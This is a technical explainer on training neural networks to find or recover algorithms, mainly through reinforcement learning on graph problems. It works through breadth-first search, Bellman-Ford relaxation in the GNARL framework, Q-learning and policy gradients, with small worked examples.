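# Learning Algorithms from Reward Alone: Reinforcement Learning Without an Expert to Copy

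## Copying an algorithm and finding one

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does with a number called the reward and making the better-scoring choices more likely. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have tried the method on algorithms, the step-by-step procedures that sort lists, plan routes and search networks. They hoped that a neural network (a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights) could be trained to find a good procedure by trial and error. Training the network to copy the recorded steps of an existing program is easier and usually gives a more dependable result, but someone has to have written that program first.

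### Breadth-first search on five nodes

An algorithm is a definite procedure that turns an input into an output. *The Role of Algorithms in Computing*, the first chapter of *Introduction to Algorithms* by Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, distinguishes a problem from the procedures that solve it. The problem of sorting specifies the correct output for each input. Insertion sort and heapsort both solve it, producing the same results through different steps. A network that sorts correctly may be using either of these procedures or a different one.

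A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining two nodes. Towns and roads make a graph, and so do computers and cables. A small example, shaped like a diamond with a tail, has nodes A, B, C, D and E and edges A–B, A–C, B–D, C–D and D–E.

Breadth-first search explores a graph outward from one node, the source. Give the source a 1 and every other node a 0. At each step a node takes the value 1 if it already had a 1 or if any of its neighbours had one. With A as the source, the search runs like this:

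| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Step 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The step at which a node turns to 1 is its distance from A in edges. The search usually also records each node's parent, the neighbour from which it reached that node, so that one can trace a shortest route back to A. A is the parent of B and C, and D is the parent of E. Either B or C can be D's parent, since the search reaches D from both at the same step.

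A graph neural network suits this kind of rule. Each node holds a list of numbers. In every round, it collects messages from its neighbours, combines them (by taking the largest value, for instance) and updates its list. A small decoder then turns the list into a prediction such as "reached" or "not reached". All nodes and rounds share the same weights, so one network can run on a graph of any size for as many rounds as it needs. The network carries out breadth-first search if its predictions after each round match the corresponding row of the table, both on this graph and on every other graph, which is the harder condition to meet.

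### Training on a program's steps

Neural algorithmic reasoning is the field that trains networks to do this by copying. Researchers run a reference implementation, meaning an existing program that works, on many small inputs and save its intermediate states, which the field calls hints. For the graph above, the hints are the rows of the table. The training loss, the number that training tries to shrink, adds the error in the final answer to the error at every step t:

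loss = output loss + Σₜ hint loss(t)

Suppose after one round the network gives node D a 0.9 probability of being reached. The hint for D at that step is 0, so the usual penalty, cross-entropy, is −ln(1 − 0.9), or about 2.3. If the network had predicted 0.1, the penalty would have been only about 0.1. Training adjusts the weights to lower the total penalty, and repeats this over thousands of examples.

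The last row of the table is all ones, as it is for any connected graph, so a network that marks every node at once gets the final set of reached nodes right without searching. Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, pointed out that plotting accuracy step by step exposes this shortcut. They also measured the benefit of training on the steps of Prim's algorithm, which finds the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all nodes. They trained on 20-node graphs and tested on 100-node ones. The network that learned the steps picked the right parent for 90% of nodes, compared with 24% for the same type of network trained to produce the final tree directly.

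Most of the field has since worked on CLRS-30, a benchmark named after the initials of the textbook's four authors. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) started from 94 algorithms and data structures in the book and kept 30 algorithms, including four sorting methods, several shortest-path methods and two string matchers. Networks train on inputs of 16 elements and are tested on inputs of 64 to measure size generalisation, which is how well something learned on small inputs works on larger ones. A standard message-passing network scored over 90% on nearly all tasks at the training size, but the best of the five original baselines averaged only about 50% at 64. Later networks do much better, and *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (2026) still treats CLRS-30 as the field's common benchmark.

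These scores count nodes one at a time, which overstates how well the networks do, because one wrong parent can ruin a whole route. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, compared scoring by node with scoring by whole graph on breadth-first search in graphs of 1,600 nodes. An established type of network got 98.5% of the nodes right but 0.0% of the graphs entirely right.

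A network trained on hints may not follow them. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) decoded the internal state of the official CLRS network for insertion sort after every round, on 64 lists of 16 numbers. By round 4 the state contained the fully sorted order for half the lists, while insertion sort finished none of them before step 14. The network largely did not follow the hints and had learned a shortcut to the answer.

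A network that reproduces every hint in training can still fail on new graphs. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, trained a network on breadth-first search 23 times, each time from a different seed (the random starting point of a run). In six of the runs, the network reproduced every hint on all 6,000 training graphs but failed on graphs that were both deep and dense. It ran correctly at first, then marked nodes as reached before the search had got to them. The training graphs had at most 16 nodes, and 99% of them were no more than five steps deep, so training had not penalised the error. The number of edges at each node, an input that breadth-first search does not need, triggered the error. Holding that input at a typical value eliminated all the failures.

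Copying can be exact, though. In their 2024 paper, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova built a network that restricts each node and edge to one of a few fixed states. After training with hints on graphs of at most 16 nodes, it made no mistakes on six graph problems at sizes up to 1,600 nodes. Because there are few states, the researchers could also check every possible change of state against the original algorithm, which guarantees correct execution on a graph of any size.

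### Why a copy needs an original

The obvious objection to training a network to copy an algorithm is that the original program already exists. *Neural algorithmic reasoning*, an essay in The Gradient by a founder of the field, quotes a reviewer who wrote, "I am just not sure that this research should even exist." The essay concedes that no network will run Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm better than the algorithm itself does, but argues that real inputs are messy. Somebody has to reduce traffic to one number per road before a classical algorithm can start, while a network that has learned the algorithm might work from the raw data. This defence seems reasonable, but it only supports making better copies of known algorithms and has no bearing on finding unknown ones.

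Copying cannot produce an unknown algorithm, because the hints used for training come from running the algorithm. Schutz, Darvariu and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling GNARLy Problems*, add that such training cannot improve on an imperfect expert either, since a perfect score on the hints means doing exactly what the expert did. The problems where a new method would help most are mostly NP-hard, so they have no known fast exact algorithm, and none exists unless P equals NP. The designers of CLRS-30 deliberately left these problems out because they wanted reliable correct answers for large inputs.

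The dependence also shows up in small ways. In the five-node graph, B and C are both correct parents for D, but the benchmark breaks ties by position in the list and accepts only B, so a network that answers C loses marks. Researchers also have to design the hints by hand for each algorithm, so that one round of messages is enough to get from each hint to the next. And a textbook procedure that does one thing at a time may be a poor fit for a network that updates all its nodes at once. Mylonas and Spyropoulos eventually built a network that runs insertion sort faithfully. It trained on lists of 16 and sorted lists of 128 without error, but only after they gave it extra supervision on the state of the algorithm's inner loop. Without that supervision, it failed even at length 16.

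### Steps, answers and rewards

Of the three levels of supervision, supervising every step gives the learner the most information. The next level removes these step-by-step hints but keeps the correct final answers. *Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks* (2024) notes that training on answers alone historically worked badly for networks learning algorithms, and that without hints all sorting algorithms look the same, since they return the same sorted list.

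Later results are more mixed. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (2022), by Mahdavi and colleagues, compared the same networks with and without hints on CLRS-30 and found that hints sometimes hurt performance. A standard message-passing network scored higher without hints on 22 of the 30 tasks. Removing hints raised its score on bubble sort from 5% to 50% but lowered its score on binary search from 37% to 7%.

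In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023) went further by training a network without hints, the correct intermediate states. The network still decoded its intermediate state and fed it back in. For sorting and a few other problems, they added a training objective that isn't tied to a particular algorithm. The lists (3, 9, 5) and (10, 40, 20) have their elements in the same relative order, so any method that sorts by comparing elements makes the same moves on both. They trained the network to represent such pairs alike at every step. On lists of 64 elements, it scored 98.7%, against 32% to 80% for a baseline trained with hints, depending on which sorting algorithm the baseline was copying. Long sequential procedures remained difficult, and the network trained without hints scored only about 35% on depth-first search.

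The two researchers suggest that a network that doesn't have to follow a set path might find new ways to solve a problem, and that people could learn from them. They may be right, but the method still needs the correct answer for every training example, which someone has to compute. This is easy for sorting. For an NP-hard problem, it means running an exact solver, whose running time soon becomes impractical as the inputs grow.

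Learning from a reward requires less than copying an algorithm, because a program only has to score finished solutions. In the same five-node graph, {B, C, D} and {A, D} are both vertex covers, sets of nodes that touch every edge. A short program can confirm that both are valid and score {A, D} higher because it has two nodes instead of three, without knowing the smallest possible size. This measure of a finished solution is the objective function, and the reward usually comes from it. Finding the smallest cover is NP-hard in general, but scoring a proposed cover is easy. Any problem like this is a candidate for reinforcement learning, where methods such as policy gradients and Q-learning turn the scores into changes to the model's weights.

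A network trained on reward alone gets less information. For breadth-first search on the five nodes, hints supply fifteen corrections (five nodes, three steps), the final answer supplies five parents, and a reward at the end supplies one number, with no indication of which choice earned it. The line between these levels is not always clear. Schutz and colleagues, whose GNARL framework recasts graph problems as series of scored decisions, trained a network to do breadth-first search using only rewards. One of those rewards counted the nodes whose distance from the source matched a reference solution, so the scoring program had the answer even though the network never saw it.

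### What "discovered an algorithm" can mean

Claims that a network discovered an algorithm vary a great deal in strength, and it helps to have names for the main kinds.

The weakest kind of finding is recovery, in which a network learns to carry out a known algorithm without ever seeing its steps. This adds nothing to computer science, but it is a good test of a training method because people can compare the result with the original. Correct answers alone don't establish recovery, as the insertion-sort shortcut shows. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) trained their discrete network on breadth-first search from final answers only, and it never reached a perfect validation score. When they inspected the best versions, they found that a network with k states mostly used them to label the first k layers around the source. This closely resembles breadth-first search but fails on any graph deeper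 than the ones in training.

A stronger claim is that the network found a better heuristic for some family of inputs. Heuristics are fast rules that usually give decent solutions, and people rely on them for NP-hard problems. A trained network can be one more heuristic, though nobody can state the procedure its weights encode. The evidence for the claim is a comparison of average results, which holds only for the kinds and sizes of input tested and means little if the rival heuristics were weak. Results also depend heavily on the random seed, and anyone who wants to use the method needs to know if only one run in five beats the old rule.

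The strongest claim is that training found a new procedure that people can write down without the network and check themselves, by proof or by working through every case. The state-by-state verification of the discrete networks is an example of such a check, although the algorithm it verified was an old one. Showing that a procedure is new takes separate evidence, usually a search of the existing literature. The reliability of training hardly matters for this kind of claim, because a procedure that passes the check is correct even if a thousand other runs failed.

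## Turning a problem into a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning scores choices, so the first step is to rewrite the problem as a series of choices, usually as a Markov decision process, which has five parts. The table lists these parts for the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. It largely follows the setup in *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (Darvariu, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024).

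| Part | Meaning | In the round-trip problem |
|---|---|---|
| States | The situations the task can be in | The cities visited so far, in order |
| Actions | The choices open in a state | The next city |
| Transition function | The rule that turns a state and an action into the next state | Add the chosen city to the list |
| Reward | The number that comes back after an action | Zero until the end, then minus the length of the trip |
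| Horizon | The maximum number of steps | The number of cities |

A policy assigns a probability to each action available in a state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a run. When a robot moves, its next state is uncertain, so the general definition lets the transition function return probabilities. On graph problems, the designer can usually write the transitions and rewards down exactly, as Darvariu and colleagues point out, so the environment is a short program.

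"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Algorithms fit this well. In insertion sort, the next step depends only on the current order of the list, the element being inserted and the position reached so far. But most networks in neural algorithmic reasoning kept a kind of memory by passing hidden numbers from one round to the next. Bohde, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Markov Property of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, removed this memory and scored higher on 23 of the 30 CLRS-30 tasks, by 67 percentage points on depth-first search. Scores fell on a few others, where mistakes early in training piled up from step to step.

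### One recipe for graph algorithms

GNARL, the framework of Schutz and colleagues, turns every graph problem into a series of decisions in the same way. A state consists of input features that never change, such as the edges and their weights, and state features that the algorithm updates, such as the distances found so far. Each action picks one node, so an algorithm that works on edges needs two actions per edge, and an algorithm that works on triangles needs three per triangle. The transition function then applies the algorithm's basic update to the chosen nodes. The reward, when training uses one, is normally the change in the objective function.

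When an edge is chosen by picking its two nodes in turn, the state has to record the first node because the next state depends on it. GNARL therefore adds a feature for the phase (first or second pick) and one for the node picked in each phase. Without these features, the process would not be Markov.

The network that serves as the policy reads all the features afresh at every pick. After some rounds of message passing, each node v has a list of numbers h(v), and the network computes one more list, g, from a summary of the whole graph. The closer a node's list is to g, the more probable the pick:

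probability of v ∝ exp(−distance between h(v) and g, divided by T)

T is a learned number that controls how strongly the policy concentrates probability on its highest-scoring choices. Nothing in this formula depends on the number of nodes, so the same weights work on a graph of any size.

### Shortest paths on four nodes

In the shortest-path problem every edge has a weight, such as a driving time, and the task is to find the lowest-weight route from a source to every other node. The University of Illinois' *Shortest Paths*, a textbook chapter, derives the standard methods from a single operation. Each node v keeps a tentative distance d(v) and a parent. An edge from u to v with weight w is "tense" if going through u would be an improvement:

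d(u) + w < d(v)

Relaxing the edge means replacing d(v) with d(u) + w and making u the parent of v. Lester Ford's general algorithm relaxes tense edges in any order until none are left. The distances are then correct if no cycle has a negative total weight. Bellman-Ford, the version in CLRS-30, repeatedly sweeps over all the edges until nothing changes.

Schutz and colleagues took the CLRS-30 program apart. They put the update into the transition function and left out the test for whether the edge is tense, which the policy has to learn. The input features are the edge weights and the source. The state features are each node's distance, its parent and a mark showing whether the algorithm has reached it, plus the phase and the picked nodes. On the second pick, v, with u as the first, the transition function does this:

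d(v) ← d(u) + w(u, v)
parent(v) ← u
reached(v) ← 1

Take a source S and nodes A, B and C, with edges S–A of weight 4, S–B of weight 1, A–B of weight 2, A–C of weight 1 and B–C of weight 5. Suppose that the policy picks S first. Nothing changes except that the state records S and moves to the second phase. If it then picks A, the transition function relaxes the edge from S to A, so A gets the distance 0 + 4 = 4 and the parent S. The run might go on like this:

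| Picks | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | not reached | not reached | not reached |
| S, A | 4 via S | not reached | not reached |
| S, B | 4 via S | 1 via S | not reached |
| B, C | 4 via S | 1 via S | 6 via B |
| B, A | 3 via B | 1 via S | 6 via B |
| A, C | 3 via B | 1 via S | 4 via A |

The last row, reached after ten picks, is correct. A better policy would pick S and B, then B and A, then A and C, and finish in six picks. Six is the minimum because each of the three nodes other than S needs at least one relaxation.

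*Non-adaptive Bellman-Ford* (2024) gives the general rule for when an order works. A run computes the correct distance to a node if and only if it relaxes the edges of some shortest path to that node in path order, possibly with other relaxations in between. The shortest path to C goes through B and then A. Both runs relax its three edges in order, but the slower one makes two unnecessary relaxations along the way.

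The rule assumes that an unhelpful relaxation does no harm. That is true of the textbook version, which compares the two distances and keeps the smaller, as UC Irvine's lecture notes *Relaxation algorithms* state explicitly. GNARL's transition function overwrites the old distance without comparing. If the policy picks S and then A after the last row of the table, A goes back to a distance of 4. Picking A and then S is worse, because it gives the source a distance of 3 + 4 = 7 and the parent A, and no later pick can bring the source back to 0, since every edge adds some weight.

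### Masks make answers valid, not correct

GNARL uses an action mask to rule out picks that make no sense in a given state. The designer writes a rule listing the available actions for each state, and every other action gets a probability of zero. In the Bellman-Ford environment, the first pick must be a node the run has already reached, and the second must be one of its neighbours. Suppose the run has reached only S and B, and the network's raw probabilities for the first pick are 0.2 for S, 0.3 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.1 for C. The mask removes A and C, and rescaling leaves S with 1/3 and B with 2/3.

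With a suitable mask, every finished run gives a valid solution, one that satisfies the problem's constraints. In the round-trip problem, the mask removes cities already on the list and the run ends when none are left, so even a policy that picks at random produces a round trip that visits each city once. In vertex cover, the mask removes nodes already in the set, and the run ends as soon as every edge has at least one end in the set. On the five-node graph from the last section, a policy could end with {A, D} or with the larger {B, C, D}.

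This saves computing time. Schutz and colleagues timed an earlier network for planning round trips. The network scored the links between cities, and a search procedure then used the scores to assemble a valid trip. The search took about half of the running time.

Correctness is a stricter standard. For problems with exact answers, Schutz and colleagues count a solution as correct if the reference algorithm could have produced it under some ordering of the nodes. This is fairer than the CLRS-30 rule, which accepts only one answer. They sampled their breadth-first search policy 100 times on one 64-node graph and got 100 different trees, all correct.

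No mask of this kind can guarantee correctness, because it doesn't separate the good picks from the bad ones among those it permits. In the shortest-path environment, the mask guarantees even less than in the round-trip problem. It ensures that every node's parent is a real neighbour, but after the bad pick of A and then S, the parents form a loop, leading from C to A to B to S and back to A.

On graphs of 64 nodes, policies trained to imitate an expert were correct on every graph for breadth-first and depth-first search, on 93.6% of graphs for Bellman-Ford and on 59% for Prim's algorithm. For the last two algorithms, the evaluation program has a reference solution and ends the run as soon as the policy's answer matches it. The policy therefore doesn't have to detect when it has finished, although one more pick could spoil a finished answer. Schutz and colleagues tested the effect of early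 stopping by giving it to a standard CLRS-30 network, along with twice the usual number of rounds. The network's score on Bellman-Ford rose only from 12.4% to 14.8%, so early stopping doesn't explain GNARL's lead. Someone without a reference solution could get the same effect by checking after each relaxation whether any edge was still tense, but that check makes the comparison that the policy was supposed to learn.

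### What is left to discover

In this environment, the policy learns where and when to apply relaxation, as Schutz and colleagues say. It doesn't invent the step, because a person wrote it into the transition function. GNARL also needs its environment to run, so someone has to know the basic steps of building a solution before training starts.

How much remains depends on where the designer draws the line. Here are four ways to set up shortest paths, with the fewest steps each would need on the four-node graph:

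| What one update does | What the policy has to learn | Fewest steps |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxes one edge and always overwrites (GNARL) | Which edges are tense, and a good order | 6 picks |
| Relaxes one edge only if it is tense | A good order | 6 picks |
| Relaxes all tense edges out of one node | A good order of nodes | 3 picks |
| Relaxes all tense edges in the graph | Nothing | 3 rounds |

Schutz and colleagues considered letting the policy pick a single node and relaxing all its outgoing edges. This would have taken far fewer steps, but they decided against it because the transition function would then contain most of the algorithm.

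Restricting the mask to tense edges would have been a smaller change with a larger effect. Every policy would then solve every graph, even one that picked edges at random, because Ford's algorithm is correct whatever order it relaxes them in. The 6.4% failure rate would fall to zero, and the policy would only have to learn to be fast. So the accuracy score on Bellman-Ford largely measures whether the network has learned one comparison between two sums. The framework does make this kind of comparison for the policy in its environment for Prim's algorithm, where the transition function compares the new edge with the old one and keeps the lighter, but the policy still fails on four graphs in ten.

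Schutz and colleagues argue that a designer who knows the structure of a problem should build it in, so that learning can focus on the harder problem of order. This seems right for getting good results, but it means the network can be credited with discovering only what the designer left open. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Must Explain When Neuralization Adds Value*, a position paper, argues that the field is vague about its boundary with machine learning for optimisation, and GNARL sits on that boundary.

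The choice of relaxation order still matters. *Randomized Speedup of the Bellman–Ford Algorithm* (2011) showed that shuffling the nodes at the start cuts the worst-case expected number of relaxations to two-thirds of the previous best, from 1970. The 2024 paper on fixed orders proved that the 1970 method is the best possible if the order is set in advance without randomness.

Larger gains came from choosing the order based on the graph. Dijkstra's algorithm, which requires non-negative weights, always works outward from the nearest node it hasn't yet processed. To find that node, it keeps a frontier of candidates sorted by distance, and the sorting takes time proportional to n log n for n nodes. Duan, Mao and colleagues (2025) reduced this sorting in *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths*. They run a small number of rounds, k, of Bellman-Ford from the frontier,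 which finishes every node whose shortest path from the frontier has at most k edges. Each remaining node depends on a frontier node that has at least k nodes whose shortest paths pass through it. There can't be many such frontier nodes, and only these, called pivots, go on to the next stage. On a graph with m edges, the time grows as m(log n)^(2/3), and this was the first method to beat Dijkstra's on directed graphs with few edges. For a million nodes, log n is about 20 and (log n)^(2/3) is about 7, though the formula omits constant factors that could cancel the gain.

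Roditty and Kadria (2026), in *A Faster Undirected Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm*, set another speed record for undirected graphs. They improved on a 2023 method by replacing many small Dijkstra searches with a single run of a Bellman-Ford variant.

Even a policy that learned a perfect order for relaxing edges wouldn't be a faster algorithm in the sense that Duan and colleagues mean, though it would be interesting to study. The new methods save time on deciding which edge to relax next, and GNARL's step count doesn't include that time. Each pick takes a full pass of the network over the graph, and the state has nowhere to keep a list of pivots between picks.

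### The cost in steps

One pick at a time is slow. Schutz and colleagues counted the steps on 64-node graphs for GNARL and for standard networks, which update every node in each round:

| Algorithm | Standard network, rounds | GNARL, picks |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 3.4 | 128 |
| Depth-first search | 192 | 128 |
| Bellman-Ford | 6.4 | 475 |
| Prim | 65 | 3,630 |

Depth-first search is the exception, since it visits nodes one at a time and so gains nothing from parallel rounds. The figure for Prim's algorithm is so high because failed runs continue to the horizon of 8,192 picks, while successful runs average 462.

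The two columns count different things. In a 64-node graph with half of all possible edges, one parallel round of Bellman-Ford can relax about 2,000 edges (counting each direction separately), whereas GNARL relaxes about 240 in the whole run. But GNARL has to run its network once per pick, which takes up most of the computing time. On one processor core, it took 8.3 seconds per graph for Bellman-Ford, which the textbook program finishes in a tiny fraction of a second.

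In successful Bellman-Ford runs, the policy averaged 400 picks, while the expert it had learned from averaged 447. Schutz and colleagues take this as a sign that a learned policy can improve on its reference algorithm.

It is weak evidence, partly because the average leaves out failed runs. Over all runs, the policy averaged 475 picks, more than the expert. Even that average is too low, because failed runs were stopped at twice the expert's length and would have needed more picks to finish, if they finished at all. The failures weren't obviously on harder graphs. They averaged 923 picks, so the expert needed around 460 on the same graphs, close to its usual figure. The gap of 47 picks among the successful runs may be real, but it isn't much larger than the spread of about 30 picks between the five trained networks.

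The expert is also a weak baseline because it picks at random, first among the nodes that have a tense edge and then among that node's tense edges. Dijkstra's 1959 rule, applied to single edges, would always choose the edge that reaches a new node at the smallest total distance. Each relaxation would then be final, so a graph of 64 nodes would need only 63 relaxations. At two picks each, that is 126 picks, less than a third of what the policy needed.

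Finally, these policies learned by imitation, and training by reward alone worked far worse on this problem. Nothing in their training rewarded short runs, although Schutz and colleagues broke ties between saved versions of the network in favour of the one that finished sooner. The gain is most likely a side effect of imitation. The expert spreads its choices evenly over the improving edges, while the trained policy always takes the most probable one. If the network has even a slight bias towards light edges, for example, that bias decides every step, which would tend to shorten the run on graphs like these.

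## How a score trains the network

The Bellman-Ford policies that produced those step counts learned by copying an expert. Schutz and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on rewards alone. Both networks take a graph as input and pick a node, and only the signal that adjusts their weights differs.

### From a graph to a choice of node

Schutz and colleagues call their design encode-process-act. Networks in neural algorithmic reasoning normally end with a decoder that predicts the algorithm's next state. GNARL replaces the decoder with a stage that assigns a probability to each available action.

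In the encoding stage, learned linear maps turn each feature into a list of 64 numbers, and the network combines the lists that belong to the same node, edge or graph. For vertex cover, a node's features are its weight, whether it is already in the cover and whether it was the last pick. The processing stage uses message passing. Vertex cover takes four rounds, so each node's final list h(v) can reflect information from up to four edges away.

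To act, the network compares each h(v) with the list g, using the softmax formula from the last section. The list g is called the proto-action, and it in effect describes the node to pick next. The resulting probability of picking v in state s is written π(v | s). Suppose three nodes lie at distances 1.5, 1 and 1.5 from the proto-action. The middle node gets a probability of 45% if the formula's learned number T is 1, and 79% if T is 0.25.

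### A vertex cover with three nodes

A small example is enough to compare the training methods. The task is to find the vertex cover with the lowest total weight on a path a–b–c whose nodes have weights 1, 1.5 and 1. Node b touches both edges, so it is a cover by itself, with weight 1.5. The only cover without b is {a, c}, which has weight 2.

As in GNARL's vertex cover environment, a run picks nodes until they form a cover. The reward for each pick is minus the node's weight, so the rewards in a run add up to minus the weight of the cover.

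| First pick | Reward for that pick | Average total if later picks are random | Best possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −1 | −2.25 | −2 |
| b | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| c | −1 | −2.25 | −2 |

The −2.25 is the average over the second pick. After a, a random policy picks c half of the time and finishes at −2, and picks b the other half and finishes at −2.5.

The reward for the first pick is best for a and c, but the totals are best for b. A learning method has to work out one of the last two columns from the second, using only the rewards from runs it has tried.

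### Q-learning

Q-learning trains the network to predict the last column. Q(s, v) is the total reward from picking v in state s and then picking as well as possible until the end. Once the predictions are good, the policy is to pick the node with the highest Q.

Dai, Khalil and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Combinatorial Optimization Algorithms over Graphs*, built a system called S2V-DQN on this idea, and it learned to find covers close to the smallest on its test graphs. Its network gives each node v a list μ(v), which starts at zero, and updates all the lists together for a few rounds:

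μ(v) ← relu(θ₁x(v) + θ₂ Σ μ(u) + θ₃ Σ relu(θ₄w(v, u)))

Here x(v) is 1 if v is already in the solution and 0 if not, w(v, u) is the weight of the edge between v and u, both sums run over the neighbours u of v, and relu replaces negative numbers with zero. The network then calculates Q(s, v) from the node's own list and the sum of all the lists, using three more sets of weights.

Nobody knows the correct Q values in advance, so Q-learning builds a target from the reward it observed and the network's own current prediction for the next state s′:

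y = r + γ maxᵥ′ Q(s′, v′)
loss = (y − Q(s, v))²

The number γ (gamma) is a discount on later rewards, and γ = 1 counts them in full. On the path, suppose all the predictions start at zero. Picking b ends the run, so its target is −1.5. Picking a gives a target of −1 + 0 = −1, so at first the network wrongly learns that a is the better choice. After it has learned that picking c gives another −1, the target for a becomes −1 − 1 = −2, and b has the higher target. Information about the end of a run travels back one pick at a time, which is slow if a cover needs fifty picks.

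S2V-DQN shortens the trip by adding up the rewards from n actual picks before using a prediction:

y = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γ maxᵥ′ Q(sₜ₊ₙ, v′)

With n = 2, a run that starts with a has a target of −2 or −2.5 straight away, and both are worse than −1.5. But the target now depends on the second pick. If the picks are random, the average target for a is −2.25, while the value Q-learning is meant to learn is −2.

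During training, S2V-DQN usually picks the node with the highest Q, but with a small probability ε it picks a random node. It stores its picks and their results in a memory and trains on random batches from it. Q-learning is "off-policy", meaning it can learn from picks that an older version of the policy made. Dai and colleagues chose it partly for this reason. Policy gradients, the main alternative, need new runs after every change to the policy.

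Running a Q-network over every candidate at each step is slow when there are many candidates. In *Projecting Latent RL Actions*, Terranova, Cabellos-Aparicio and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with predicting a single proto-action and taking the nearest valid action. The second approach was up to 6.41 times faster and generalised up to 75% better to unseen graphs. The speedup matters most when an action is something like a whole path through a network, because the number of paths grows much faster than the number of nodes.

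### Policy gradients, with one update by hand

Policy gradient methods skip the Q values and adjust the probabilities directly. The oldest, REINFORCE, runs the policy and then changes the weights θ in this direction, averaged over many runs:

(Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)) × (total reward of the run)

The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the weights that most quickly raises the quantity after it. So each choice in the run becomes more likely in proportion to the total reward, or less likely if the total is negative. On the path every total is negative, so REINFORCE lowers the probability of b whenever a run picks b. It works only because it lowers the probabilities of a and c by more when runs pick them.

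Subtracting a baseline removes much of this noise. The usual baseline is V(s), the average total reward that the current policy gets from state s onward, and the difference is called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

In this formula, Q is calculated with the current policy making the later picks, so it corresponds to the third column of the table. For a policy that picks uniformly at random, V at the start is (−2.25 − 1.5 − 2.25) / 3 = −2. The advantage of b is −1.5 + 2 = +0.5, and the advantage of a or c is −2.25 + 2 = −0.25.

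To do the update by hand, treat the softmax score of each node as its own adjustable number θ(s, a), starting at zero. The gradient then has a simple form, which *Beyond Stationarity* (2023) uses for tasks with a fixed maximum length:

∂J/∂θ(s, a) = ρ(s) × π(a | s) × A(s, a)

J is the expected total reward, and ρ(s) is the probability that a run reaches s, which is 1 for the starting state. With a step size of 1, the update looks like this:

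| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Advantage | −0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| Change in score | −0.083 | +0.167 | −0.083 |
| Probability after | 30.5% | 39.1% | 30.5% |

The probability of b rises even though its reward is the worst of the three. The same update also raises the probability of picking c second, after a, from 50% to 52%. Together, the changes raise the expected total from −2 to about −1.95.

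Progress then slows. Repeating the exact update raises b's probability past 90% after 15 rounds, but reaching 99% takes nearly a hundred more. As the policy settles on b, the average V approaches the value of b, so b's advantage shrinks towards zero, while a and c contribute little to the update because their probabilities are small. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that with exact gradients the distance from the best possible value shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates. The policy never reaches that value exactly, since a softmax gives a probability of exactly 1 only if a score is infinite, as *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) points out.

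In a real network, the same weights produce all the scores, so the scores can't be adjusted independently. Nodes a and c have the same node weight and the same position in the graph, so a graph neural network has to give them the same probability. An update that favours b also favours nodes in other graphs whose lists look similar, so an update that improves the choices on one graph can make them worse on another.

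### Limiting each update: PPO

Training doesn't have access to the −2.25 either, so it has to estimate that value from sampled runs, usually with the help of a second network, the critic, which predicts V(s). Suppose the critic correctly predicts −2 at the start. A run that picks a and then c returns −2, so its estimated advantage is 0 and the first pick produces no update to the policy. A run that picks a and then b has an estimated advantage of −0.5. Only the average over many runs is −0.25.

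Since samples are noisy and take time to collect, it is tempting to use each batch for several updates. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, warned that doing this with the plain policy gradient often makes destructively large changes to the policy. Their method, PPO, compares the new probability of an action with its probability when the run took place:

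r = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

and maximises the average of

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where clip keeps r between the two limits, A is the estimated advantage, and ε is a fixed number such as 0.2 (unrelated to the ε in Q-learning). For node b, which had a probability of 1/3 and has a positive advantage, the upper limit is 1.2 × 1/3 = 40%. The update above took b to 39.1%, just inside it. A second update on the same batch would take b past 40%, where the formula becomes flat and the batch gives no further push. If b's probability had gone down by mistake, the minimum would leave the full penalty in place. The limit isn't strict, because updates driven by other states can still move b through the shared weights.

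Schulman and colleagues tested the effect of the limit on seven simulated robotics tasks with three seeds each, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. PPO with ε = 0.2 scored 0.82. The same method without the limit scored −0.39, worse than random on average, largely because it failed badly on one task. Continuous robot control is very different from graph problems, so the exact scores are weak evidence about vertex covers, but the reason for limiting updates applies to both.

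The full PPO objective also subtracts the critic's squared error and can add an entropy bonus. The bonus is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread, which encourages the policy to keep trying different actions. GNARL's reward-trained policies use PPO with γ = 1. Each round of training collects 1,024 picks, makes ten passes over them and then discards them, for ten million picks in total. The critic uses the same graph summary as the policy and is not needed after training.

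### Copying b instead

The network learns to pick b faster by imitation. For vertex cover, Schutz and colleagues used an exact solver as the expert. The expert gives equal probability to each node left to pick in the best cover. On the path, b is the only such node, so it gets 100%.

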